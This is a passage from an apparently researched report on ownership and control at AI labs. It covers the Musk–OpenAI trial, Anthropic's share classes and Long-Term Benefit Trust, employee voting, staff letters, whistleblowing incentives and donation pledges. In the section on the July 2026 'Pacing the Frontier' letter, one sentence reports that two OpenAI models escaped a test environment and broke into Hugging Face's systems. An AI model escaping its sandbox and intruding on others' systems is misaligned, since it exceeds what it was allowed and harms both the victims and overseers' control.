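Musk's lawyers tried to show that OpenAI's leaders had changed its structure to enrich themselves. Their main example was Brockman. AP's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026) reported his testimony that he had invested none of his own money in OpenAI. His stake was about 3.5% of the company's $852 billion valuation.

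Steven Molo, one of Musk's lawyers, confronted Brockman with a 2017 entry from his private journal that read, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Brockman answered that money was secondary to his work, according to the Daily Tribune (2026). He said his stake dated from 2018, when OpenAI's commercial success was uncertain, and that he had not taken part in the board's vote on his pay.

The journal is good evidence that one founder, Brockman, was thinking about becoming very rich while OpenAI was considering a for-profit arm, but it is weak evidence about the removal of the caps eight years later. Brockman was also an unusual employee. He held stakes in two start-ups backed by Altman and a percentage of Altman's family fund, and Musk's side argued that these ties gave him a reason to support Altman (Khaleej Times, *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to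 Altman*, 2026).

Altman has said he owns no stake in OpenAI, Quartz noted. If so, he did not profit directly from removing the caps, although he led the conversion. He could still have gained indirectly. Asplund pointed out in 2023 that Altman had invested in other AI companies and in Helion, an energy company that had agreed to sell electricity to Microsoft.

Sutskever disclosed a stake of about $7 billion, according to The Next Web's *Ilya Sutskever discloses $7bn OpenAI stake during Musk-OpenAI litigation*. Lightcap's figures had implied a stake of about $4 billion in 2023, and OpenAI's valuation had since risen roughly tenfold, so Sutskever may have sold a large part of his equity, or the earlier estimate may have been too high.

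The court never decided whether money had motivated any of them. On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jury did not rule on his complaint that OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk called the result a technicality and said he would appeal (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss*, 2026).

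### Can employee pressure be separated from investor pressure?

Investors attached conditions to billions of dollars in funding, and OpenAI publicly named their requirements as a reason for converting. There is no comparable record of employees demanding an end to the profit caps through a petition, a threat to resign or a negotiation. The need for capital is therefore enough to explain the conversion, and employee pressure was at most an additional cause.

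The timing also suggests that the push came from investors. OpenAI announced its plan 13 months after the staff revolt but less than three months after the October 2024 funding round. This is only a rough guide, because planning must have begun before the announcement and perhaps before the round.

Employees may still have had influence without asking for anything. After November 2023, any director could guess that there would be trouble if OpenAI's structure made staff equity much less valuable than a rival's. Board papers discussing this risk, or recruitment records showing that candidates had turned down OpenAI because of the caps, would be good evidence of this influence. The trial evidence that reached the press dealt mostly with founders and executives.

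The two groups' interests were also hard to separate. Asplund observed that the growth of employees' equity was directly linked to Altman's success at raising money. Employees who wanted their units to gain value therefore had good reason to hope investors got the terms they asked for, and could leave the bargaining to the investors.

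## Do employees' shares give them a vote?

OpenAI's conversion gave its staff ordinary stock, which at most companies lets holders vote on board members and major changes such as mergers. But employees usually control far fewer votes than the value of their shares would suggest. At the leading AI labs, founders or a nonprofit can outvote them.

Options and restricted stock units (RSUs) carry no vote, because the holder does not own a share yet. An engineer with 100,000 RSUs that become shares only when the company lists its stock has no votes until then, even after four years of work. Someone with options gets votes only by paying to exercise them, and an employee who sells shares in a tender offer passes the votes to the buyer.

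Some founders also hold stock with extra votes, which can let them outvote staff and outside investors while owning a much smaller part of the company. This is common among founder-led companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

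Anthropic's seven co-founders had no extra votes while the company was private. They own about 240 million shares each, or roughly 1.3% of the company. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the LessWrong forum, explains that holders of common stock elected two of the seven directors under the private charter. Dario and Daniela Amodei held both seats. The founders together owned about a tenth of the company, so other current and former employees may have held more common stock than they did. If so, these employees and ex-employees could in theory have voted both Amodeis off the board. An unpublished voting agreement may have ruled this out, and there is no sign that anyone tried.

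In September 2026, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a new structure that would give the founders control of most votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Employees who already owned shares were presumably among those asked, and by approving the structure they would give up some of their own influence.

### Who votes at Anthropic

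The new structure took effect with the IPO and has five classes of common stock. Three of them exist only to assign votes and carry no claim on profits.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, employees who own ordinary shares | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners; Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Yes | None, except where the law requires one |
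| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

The founders' company can win the general vote alone. That vote covers whatever goes to stockholders as a body, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Issuing more Class A stock doesn't dilute the Class F share, and Lichtenberg notes that each founder could give away 98% of their stock and still have a say in how the company votes.

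The founders can also vote their own Class A shares. If Anthropic has about 18 billion shares, a third of them Class N, the founders hold roughly 14% of Class A, which brings them to about 57% of the general vote. Investors in the offering bought 1.127 billion shares, including the extra stock the banks took under their option (Anthropic, 2026), which gives those investors less than 5% of the general vote.

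Employees' Class A shares can still matter in two situations. If most founders cannot agree how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so Class A holders decide the result. The Class F share also disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at their company for 90 days, leaving Class A alone to decide the general vote. According to KSL's Reuters report, *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would also divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so stockholders could no longer replace all their directors in one year.

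Even then, employees' voting power could shrink as business partners sell their shares. Class N shares generally become Class A shares when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google owns 13.4%, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article based on the final prospectus. If employees held 15% of the Class A shares and both companies sold all their stock to unaffiliated buyers, the employees' portion would fall to about 10.5%.

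The Long-Term Benefit Trust has the most power over the board. It has five trustee positions, one of which was vacant at the listing. Zinner adds that existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, that terms last one year and can be renewed without limit, and that one of the trust's four choices of director needs further approval.

Accounts differ on what else the trust can do. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can stop company decisions. But Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that Anthropic's filing expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. The two accounts are compatible if the trust stops decisions through the directors it appoints. According to loops, the private charter required Anthropic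 to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, which would give the trust time to stop them through those directors.

### What Class E adds

In its October filing, Anthropic defined Class E as stock for employees, "excluding our co-founders", that carries a vote "only on certain limited matters". Employees hold it in addition to any ordinary shares they own. It pays no dividends and has no claim on the company's assets, so its only value to an employee is the vote.

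Class E does not give staff a seat on the board. Popular AI noted that the trust and the founders' company can together elect every director. Class E also has no part in the general vote. Shareholders are unlikely to vote on a decision such as whether to release a dangerous model, because companies normally leave such matters to managers and directors. Even the board's role in such decisions is uncertain. Kevin Frazier, a law lecturer and director of an AI programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker for *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026) that he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board on them.

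Commentators have given only general descriptions of the matters Class E covers. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic goes public*, calls them "a few narrow matters". Popular AI refers to "specified protections", which suggests that Class E is meant to protect parts of the company's structure from change. Neither lists the matters or gives the number of votes per employee, the majority required or the rule for people who leave. The definition on the cover of Anthropic's filing also omits these details, which determine whether Class E is a real veto or a formality.

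How votes are allotted could decide which employees have the most influence. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, and the 500 who joined earliest own 80% of all staff equity. The early group would have 10% of the votes if each person had one vote, and 80% if each share had one. As a compromise, each person's votes could be proportional to the square root of their shares, which would give the early group 40%. Because Class E has no economic rights, Anthropic could give everyone the same number of Class E shares without changing anyone's pay.

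How the majority is counted matters just as much, because many employees may not vote. If 3,000 of the 5,000 employees vote and 2,400 of them vote yes, a proposal has the support of 80% of voters but only 48% of all employees. It would pass if the rule required a majority of votes cast, but fail if it required a majority of all Class E shares.

A rule on what happens to departing employees' Class E stock would determine whether people who resign in protest can still vote. Cancelling the stock would keep people who have joined a competitor from voting on Anthropic's structure, but it would also take the vote from those who objected strongly enough to resign. Managers could influence the electorate too, since they decide whom to hire and dismiss. Zeki Data estimated that Anthropic's technical staff grew by 152% in a year, which means at least about 60% of them joined during that year. At that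 rate, most voters would soon be new employees.

### Can founders and employees overrule the trust?

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders would largely run Anthropic through the Class F share, and that "with the employees they can overrule" the trust. If he is right, Class E matters much more than its description as a vote on limited matters suggests, because the founders would need employees' consent to overrule the trust, which chooses most of the board.

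The definitions on the filing's cover support the first part of his conclusion but neither confirm nor exclude the second. The founders' 50.1% applies to general matters and to directors other than the trust's, so it does not by itself let them remove the four directors the trust chose. However, Anthropic wrote that the trust "generally" has authority over those seats, which leaves room for exceptions that could involve an employee vote. Other approvals may also be needed, because Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure requires substantial agreement from a variety of parties.

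The default legal rules would make it difficult for founders and employees to overrule the trust. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, normally requires a company's board to approve a charter change before stockholders vote on it, and the trust chose most of Anthropic's board. A class of stock also normally gets its own vote on a change that would harm its rights, and the trust holds the only Class T share. Founders and employees would therefore need a special arrangement, such as a clause that automatically ends the trust's powers once certain groups vote to end them.

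#### The earlier dispute over the trust

Long before the IPO, critics suspected that such a route existed. Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by outside lawyers who helped draft the trust, described a group of experts who would gain the power to elect a majority of the board over time. But the forum post *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently "overrule, modify, or abrogate" the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. If a modest majority of stockholders could do this, the trustees might be unable to make any decision that investors disliked.

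A later post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the company's charter. It interpreted the charter to mean that the Class T stock would last until the trust chose to convert it, and that Anthropic could not take away the holder's powers before then. In October 2026, loops read the amended charter similarly. Converting the Class T stock required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of several other classes.

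The critics could still have been right about the trust as a whole. loops presumed that stockholders could dissolve it under the trust agreement, a separate document that Anthropic had not published. A few months earlier, Fortune (2026) had described a paper that compared the bodies companies set up to guard their missions. The paper rated Anthropic's arrangement above OpenAI's and said the key difference was that investors could end Anthropic's trust by a supermajority, a majority well above half. The charter may therefore have protected the trust from the company while the unpublished agreement let large investors end it.

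Under a supermajority rule based on shares, employees had little chance of saving the trust by themselves. If ending it required 75% of the shares, for example, opponents would need more than 25% to block the change. Employees with 10% would fall short, but Amazon and Google, with 28% between them, could have blocked it if their shares counted. If Class E now gives employees a separate say, it has moved some of this blocking power from the largest owners to employees.

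### How a vote might go

A hypothetical example shows how the founders' share, employees' votes and the trust could interact. Suppose the trust replaces two directors, and the new board delays a profitable model by a year because of a safety concern. The founders think the delay is a mistake and propose ending the trust's right to choose directors.

This example uses invented rules, which may differ from Anthropic's. The proposal needs a majority of the general vote and two-thirds of all Class E shares, but no approval from the board or the trust. Each of the 6,000 employees holds one Class E share, so at least 4,000 of them must vote yes.

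The founders first decide how to vote their Class F share. Five of the seven support the proposal, so their company casts all its votes in favour. Those votes make up 50.1% of the general vote, so the proposal passes the general vote even if every Class A holder objects.

The employees then vote. Of the 6,000, 3,900 vote yes, 1,100 vote no and 1,000 don't vote. The proposal wins 78% of the votes cast but only 65% of all Class E shares, so it falls 100 votes short. The trust keeps its power and the model stays delayed. The founders can't make up the difference with their other shares, because they own no Class E stock.

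Small changes would produce a different result.

| Change to the example | General vote | Employee vote | Trust's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Passes | 65% of all shares, so it fails | Survives |
| Only votes cast count | Passes | 78% of votes cast, so it passes | Ends |
| 300 opponents resign before the vote and lose their shares | Passes | 68% of the remaining shares, so it passes | Ends |
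| The founders have no majority, and Class A votes 55% against | Fails | 65% of all shares, so it fails | Survives |

When the 300 opponents resign, the number of yes votes stays at 3,900, but the number needed falls from 4,000 to 3,800. The vote to end the trust now passes because the people who cared most about keeping it have left. Hirschman's point that exit can weaken voice would then apply to formal ballots as well as informal complaints.

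Employees' ordinary shares can also affect the result if the founders disagree. Suppose employees hold 15% of the Class A votes and the other holders split 55% to 45% against the proposal. If all the employees vote yes, the proposal gets about 53% of the Class A vote. The Class F share follows that result, so the general vote passes too.

### Would employees protect the mission or their money?

Employees have some advantages in protecting a company's mission. They know more than outside investors about how the company handles safety, and many joined because they cared about its purpose. An investor who wanted to remove the trust could buy Class A shares on the stock market but could not buy an employee's role in a Class E vote. The founders would have to persuade their own staff to approve the removal, and if the vote failed, the disagreement would be hard to hide.

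But employees who hold Class E shares also own, or expect to own, ordinary shares, so they have a financial interest in how they vote even though Class E itself carries no economic rights. Someone with $5 million of ordinary stock would lose $500,000 on paper if a safety delay cut the share price by 10%. The founders and employees might also have the same financial reason to overrule trustees who have no stake.

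The dispute at OpenAI in November 2023 shows how such a vote could favour a chief executive over a board with a duty to the mission. Employees had no formal vote, but 747 of the 770 signed a letter demanding Altman's return. In a ballot requiring the support of two-thirds of all employees, the demand would have failed only if at least 234 of the signers had voted differently. Some people signed under pressure, so a secret ballot would probably have been closer, but the demand might still have passed.

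Whether Class E helps or harms the mission depends largely on who could end the trust without it. Requiring employees' consent makes the trust safer if founders and large investors could otherwise end it by themselves. But if nobody could otherwise end the trust without the trustees' agreement, allowing founders and employees to do so weakens it. The phrase "specified protections" sounds more like the first arrangement, while Mowshowitz's reading fits both because it doesn't depend on who else could have overruled the trust before.

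There is also a case for letting someone overrule the trust. The trustees choose their own successors, and Frazier called the reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped select the first trustees, so the trustees may not be independent of management. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. If he is right, employees who care about safety might sometimes have good reason to oppose the trustees. They could act on it only if Class E covered the matter and, according to Mowshowitz, only with the founders' support.

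Class E therefore looks more useful for blocking changes than for starting them. Employees who wanted Anthropic to slow down could not use it to elect a cautious director or, probably, to delay a model. They might be able to use it to stop the founders from removing trustees or directors who wanted to slow down. This would also limit the danger that employees put their financial interest ahead of the mission, because they could only approve or block changes that someone else proposed.

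### What votes do OpenAI's staff have?

OpenAI's employees have less formal power over the structure of their company. According to Stokel-Walker, the OpenAI Foundation still chooses all the directors of the business, and an agreement with California's attorney general confirms this power. Employees therefore could not elect any directors even if they bought all the stock the Foundation doesn't own.

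Because the Foundation controls the company, a vote like Class E has no obvious place. Employees do not elect the members of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can require changes to safety procedures or stop a model's release. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that many Foundation directors also sit on the company's board, where "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Employees who shared that concern could raise it with the directors or the attorney general but could not vote the directors out.

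OpenAI's staff helped to replace most of the company's board without a vote, by threatening to leave together. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* cites OpenAI as a warning against assuming that real power in an AI company matches what is on paper. Anthropic's staff could make the same kind of threat over any issue, including those that Class E does not cover. A secret ballot, however, would let them oppose a change without risking their jobs or unvested equity.

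## Does wealth make employees more or less willing to oppose their company?

Employees usually take a risk when they vote against their managers, sign a protest letter or resign. Their equity affects how large that risk is, and could make them more cautious or more independent.

The stake hypothesis is that a large equity stake keeps employees quiet. A safety delay or a public scandal costs them money, so they have a reason to favour growth. They may sincerely believe growth is right, because people easily persuade themselves that whatever is making them rich is also good for the world. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* applied this view to the November 2023 revolt, arguing that most of OpenAI's staff preferred a conventional start-up partly because it would make their equity worth millions.

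The savings hypothesis is that money already in the bank makes people harder to intimidate. Someone with $3 million who spends $150,000 a year can live for 20 years without a salary, so they can afford to resign, hire a lawyer or refuse an assignment. Losing $1 million in equity would also change their life less than it would if they had no savings.

A share sale reduces an employee's stake and adds to their savings, so both hypotheses predict that employees will speak more freely afterwards. The hypotheses differ on whether the remaining equity or the cash matters more. The table shows their predictions, ignoring tax, for an employee with $10 million of equity and for a new hire with nothing.

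| Situation | Cash | Equity left | Stake hypothesis | Savings hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any sale | None | $10 million | Quiet | Quiet |
| After selling a tenth | $1 million | $9 million | Still mostly quiet | More outspoken |
| After selling a tenth, then the price doubles | $1 million | $18 million | Quieter than before the sale | Still more outspoken |
| After selling everything | $10 million | None | Outspoken | Outspoken |
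| New hire with no equity or savings | None | None | Outspoken | Quiet |

Most tender offers leave people in the second or third situation, where the predictions conflict. Anthropic employees who declined to sell in April 2026 stayed in the first, where both hypotheses predict caution. Selling doesn't remove all of an employee's financial interest in AI. About 40% of the stock market now depends on AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so a former holder who buys a broad index fund still has a lot of money in the industry.

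A good test would compare employees who had raised similar amounts of cash but kept different amounts of equity. Nobody appears to have done this at an AI lab. The available evidence is research on other companies, several staff letters and a few resignations.

### Do stock options discourage whistleblowing?

*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examined the stock options that ordinary employees received at US companies whose shareholders had sued over misleading financial reports. The sample covered 784 cases at 663 companies between 1996 and 2011, according to Human Resources Online's *Shares in return for silence*. The study compared each company's grants during the alleged misreporting with its grants in other years and with those of a control group.

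Fortune (2017) reported that companies accused of misreporting granted 14% more stock options during the misreporting than companies that were not accused, and that their grants fell by 32% once it stopped. Among the accused companies, those without a whistleblower had granted options averaging 2.44% of their shares, 78% more than the 1.37% at those that insiders exposed.

This pattern fits the stake hypothesis well. False accounts usually inflate the share price, so an employee who exposes them lowers the value of their own options. But the accounting professor Richard Sloan, in a published reply, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, called the evidence "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects".

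Other explanations are possible. A fast-growing company might grant many options and also be under pressure to exaggerate its profits, without intending to buy anyone's silence. A company generous with options may also treat its staff better in other ways, so fewer of them have a grievance. Rajgopal himself said that a poor workplace culture discourages whistleblowing, according to Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School* (2016).

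For options to keep a secret from getting out, they also have to deter nearly everyone who knows it. Suppose 50 employees know about a fraud and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. The probability that at least one reports it is 92%. If options reduce each person's chance to 2%, that probability is still 64%.

*How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* presents the argument that employees with stock might be more willing to report fraud, because shareholders benefit in the long run when it is stopped early. But it also cites a 2018 study by Rose, Brink and Norman in which unrestricted stock made whistleblowing less likely, possibly because people who can sell at any time may profit from a high price before the fraud becomes public. Lab employees who must wait years to sell have more reason to want problems fixed before then, at least internally.

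These findings are hard to apply to the labs. Call and colleagues studied accounting fraud, which is illegal and tends to reduce the share price when it becomes public. An employee who thinks a model is dangerous may have no crime to report, and investors may ignore the warning. The sums at stake are also much larger at the labs.

### The letters on military use

Early in 2026, the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because it wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and told the military and defence contractors to stop using its products.

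In late February, employees of Google and OpenAI published a letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*. They asked the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the same uses, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The organisers verified signers' employment but let them sign anonymously. When the letter had just over 450 signatures, almost 400 were from Google and about half were anonymous, Engadget reported. By 10 March, nearly 900 people had signed, according to Fortune (2026).

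The Decoder reported that more than 100 AI staff at Google had separately asked Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, to adopt the same limits. Workers at Amazon and Microsoft also signed letters against such contracts, according to HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*.

Google is publicly traded, so its employees can sell vested stock without needing permission. Under both hypotheses, they should therefore speak more freely than OpenAI's staff. The early signatures seem to fit, but the comparison depends heavily on how many Google employees could have signed. If all 400 Google signatories worked at Google DeepMind, about 4% of its staff had signed, compared with roughly 1% of OpenAI's. If they came from all of Google, which has well over 100,000 employees, the rate was below 0.4%.

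The savings hypothesis also doesn't easily explain why so few people at OpenAI signed. More than 600 current and former employees had sold $6.6 billion of stock the previous October, yet only 50 or 60 people at the company had signed by the time of Engadget's report. The lists don't show whether any of the signers had sold shares.

#### Why did Google's staff fail to stop the deal?

Google's employees could freely sell their shares, but that did not give them more influence. When news leaked that Google was about to accept the Pentagon's terms, nearly 600 employees signed a letter opposing the deal, and the number later reached about 1,000. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google went ahead and told staff it "proudly" worked with the military. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who had spent two months trying to stop the deal,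 publicly called its terms "shameful".

In 2018, by contrast, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, after thousands of employees signed a petition and several resigned. Google's staff could sell their stock freely in both years, so their ability to sell can't explain the different results. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had since weakened workers' bargaining position, and that Google had made it harder to organise by closing internal mailing lists and its internal social network. A DeepMind researcher said many employees didn't know about the 2026 deal. Google could also point to rivals that had accepted similar terms.

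OpenAI's staff got somewhat more of what they wanted than Google's did, even though their equity was harder to sell. OpenAI accepted a Pentagon contract shortly after Anthropic refused one. Employees objected, at least one senior person resigned and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman then apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to contain a guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance that Google's lacked. The employees may have contributed to this concession, but the boycott could explain it equally well.

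Some employees of rival labs also filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic's lawsuit over the "supply chain risk" label. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists an August 2026 court order that found the label was unlawful retaliation. There is no sign that the brief affected the ruling.

### The July 2026 appeal on the pace of AI

In *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, employees of several labs asked the US government to back international work on technical and legal means of controlling the speed of automated AI development, in which AI systems design their successors. The signers feared that this process could accelerate beyond human control, but they did not ask any company to slow down. OpenAI had recently disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company (Nolan, 2026, *More than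 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

A first-day copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By 2 August, the number had reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026). Signers included Dario Amodei, several other Anthropic co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

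The share of employees who signed the open letter was highest at Anthropic, where equity was still hard to sell. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a count of 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. DeepMind's true figure was probably lower, because the count included signers from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business.

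Taken alone, this is the opposite of what both hypotheses predict about saleable stock. But signing the July letter hardly counted as opposing the company, since Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it and Anthropic's chief executive had signed it. Anthropic also recruits people who worry about these risks, so its high signing rate may reflect who works there and what their managers think rather than their equity.

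The employers' support may also explain why a larger share of signers gave their names. On the first day, 24% of the July letter's signers were anonymous, compared with about half in the early count for the military letter. All four current OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter in June 2024 did so anonymously. But 267 people signed the July letter anonymously, so some employees may fear public attention or a future employer more than they fear their own managers.

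It is unclear whether signers acted against their financial interests. A slowdown would probably reduce the rapid growth that investors expect. But if it applied to every lab, none would fall behind its rivals, and strict rules might protect the leaders from new competitors. Some critics accused signers of seeking such rules or of exaggerating what their products could do. Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed, replied that everyone he knew on the list was sincere (O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*). They may well have been, but the position they sincerely held could also have suited them financially.

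The letter may still have influenced events by showing employees that others shared their concerns. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he had signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the need for coordination. Common knowledge is useful here, as in the earlier model of a joint threat, because each person's choice depends on what they expect others to do.

Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the letter, and he had discussed possible tools with the White House, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on labs to agree on a framework for pacing development, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). OpenAI also paused some work on its most advanced models, but Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)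 attributed the pause to the Hugging Face break-in. So the letter is one of several possible causes of these developments.

### What did people give up when they resigned?

A resignation is a better test of an employee's willingness to oppose their company than a signature, because the employee gives up more. However, few people who resign in protest disclose what happened to their equity. For example, Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, left over the Pentagon dispute, but no figure for the equity she kept or lost appears to be public.

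The equity of three other people who resigned is better documented. Kokotajlo risked losing his vested units so that he would remain free to criticise OpenAI. Ho criticised the labs' valuations while holding OpenAI stock that he couldn't sell. Coxon signed *Pacing the Frontier* under his own name and resigned from Anthropic two months later, before any of his equity had vested.

All three acted against what the simplest version of the stake hypothesis predicts. But none of them is known to have sold much stock first, so their cases don't support the savings hypothesis either. We have no example of someone who disclosed a large sale and then opposed their company because they could afford to. Such people may exist, but they have little reason to publish their finances, and employees who stay silent to protect their shares have even less reason to say so. These resignations are anecdotes, so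 they can't show how common either motive is.

Wealth can also change who works at a lab. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was worried about attracting people who cared more about money than its mission. Some applicants were reportedly spending more than $4,000 on private coaching to get a job there. If recruits who care more about money replace employees who leave after selling their shares, the staff as a whole could become less willing to oppose the company, even if no individual changes their mind.

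### How much will employees give away?

Employees who don't want to confront their employer can use their money to influence AI from outside the company. Anthropic's staff have the best-documented plans. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all seven co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, and NDTV reported that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars. In October, the founders' combined holdings were worth about $99 billion at the latest private price, which made their pledge worth nearly $80 billion (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). At the IPO price in November, the pledge was worth $112 billion.

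The founders can still withdraw their pledges to give away stock. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided when to give, how much to give at a time or who will receive it. Giving away the stock would reduce their power only slightly, because their controlling vote comes from a separate share.

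About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme. The company adds three shares for each share that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for each share that newer employees pledge. TechCrunch estimated that, at $95 a share, employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock and Anthropic would add about $53 billion. Those figures imply that about two-thirds of the pledged stock qualifies for the higher match. Anthropic has 5,300 employees, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). If only current staff made the pledges, the average is nearly $9 million per participant.

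Donation matching gives even unselfish employees a reason to care about the share price. Suppose someone holds $5 million of stock and pledges half of it to charity with a three-to-one match. Charities can expect $10 million, and the employee keeps $2.5 million. If a public warning about safety cut the share price by 10%, the employee would lose $250,000 and the charities would lose $1 million. An employee who cares mainly about doing good might therefore hesitate to criticise the company, so as not to reduce the donation. Weinberg pointed out in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that other shareholders also bear part of the cost of the company's giving.

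Most of this money hasn't reached anyone yet. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. They may also put their shares in donor-advised funds, accounts that let donors recommend grants to charities over time, with no minimum annual payout. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe". One commenter in the forum discussion *This is a good way to think about it* worried that busy Anthropic employees would put off their decisions until AI had transformed the world.

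#### Politics and AI safety

Political spending is easier to trace to companies than to their staff. In 2026, Anthropic gave $40 million of its own money to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. That donation shows what Anthropic's managers wanted rather than how employees used their wealth. The clearest example of personal spending is Brockman's donations to a group that favoured the AI industry, so employees' wealth can pay for campaigns against regulation as well as for it.

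There is no public breakdown of how much lab employees have given to AI safety groups. The best-known funder in this field is Coefficient Giving, formed by Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Since 2014 it has directed more than $8 billion to AI safety, global health and other causes. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic rather than an employee, but his grants raise a similar question about what recipients will feel free to say.

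### Will recipients criticise the donors' employer?

Suppose an AI safety charity gets $3 million of its $5 million annual budget from Anthropic employees, and its researchers find a serious flaw in one of Anthropic's models. The director may worry about publishing the report even if no donor makes a threat. The director may soften or delay it, or choose to study a different company next time. If many safety groups depend on the same donors, Anthropic could receive less scrutiny than its competitors.

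One reply is that these donations come from thousands of people, many of whom want outsiders to examine their employer. If 30 employees give the charity $100,000 each, one offended donor can withdraw only 2% of its budget. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that charities connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, had learned not to depend too heavily on any one funder. The cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried had been one of the movement's main backers before he went to prison for fraud.

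But 30 colleagues are less independent than 30 unrelated donors. They hear the same arguments at work, and they can all give less if Anthropic's share price falls. Transferring the stock to a nonprofit only partly removes this dependence on the share price. A spokesperson said that Tuna and Moskovitz had transferred their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally, but the nonprofit presumably still has more to spend if the price rises.

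No study appears to have measured whether grants from Anthropic's staff make safety groups less critical of the company. Researchers could compare what these groups published about Anthropic before and after receiving the money, and include similar groups that received none. Donors could reduce the pressure on recipients by selling their stock before making a grant and by promising several years of funding that doesn't depend on what the recipient publishes.

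## What changes when an AI lab lists on the stock market?

Before Anthropic listed, its employees could sell shares only when the company arranged a sale, at a price fixed in advance. They can now sell on a published timetable, at a market price that changes throughout the day.

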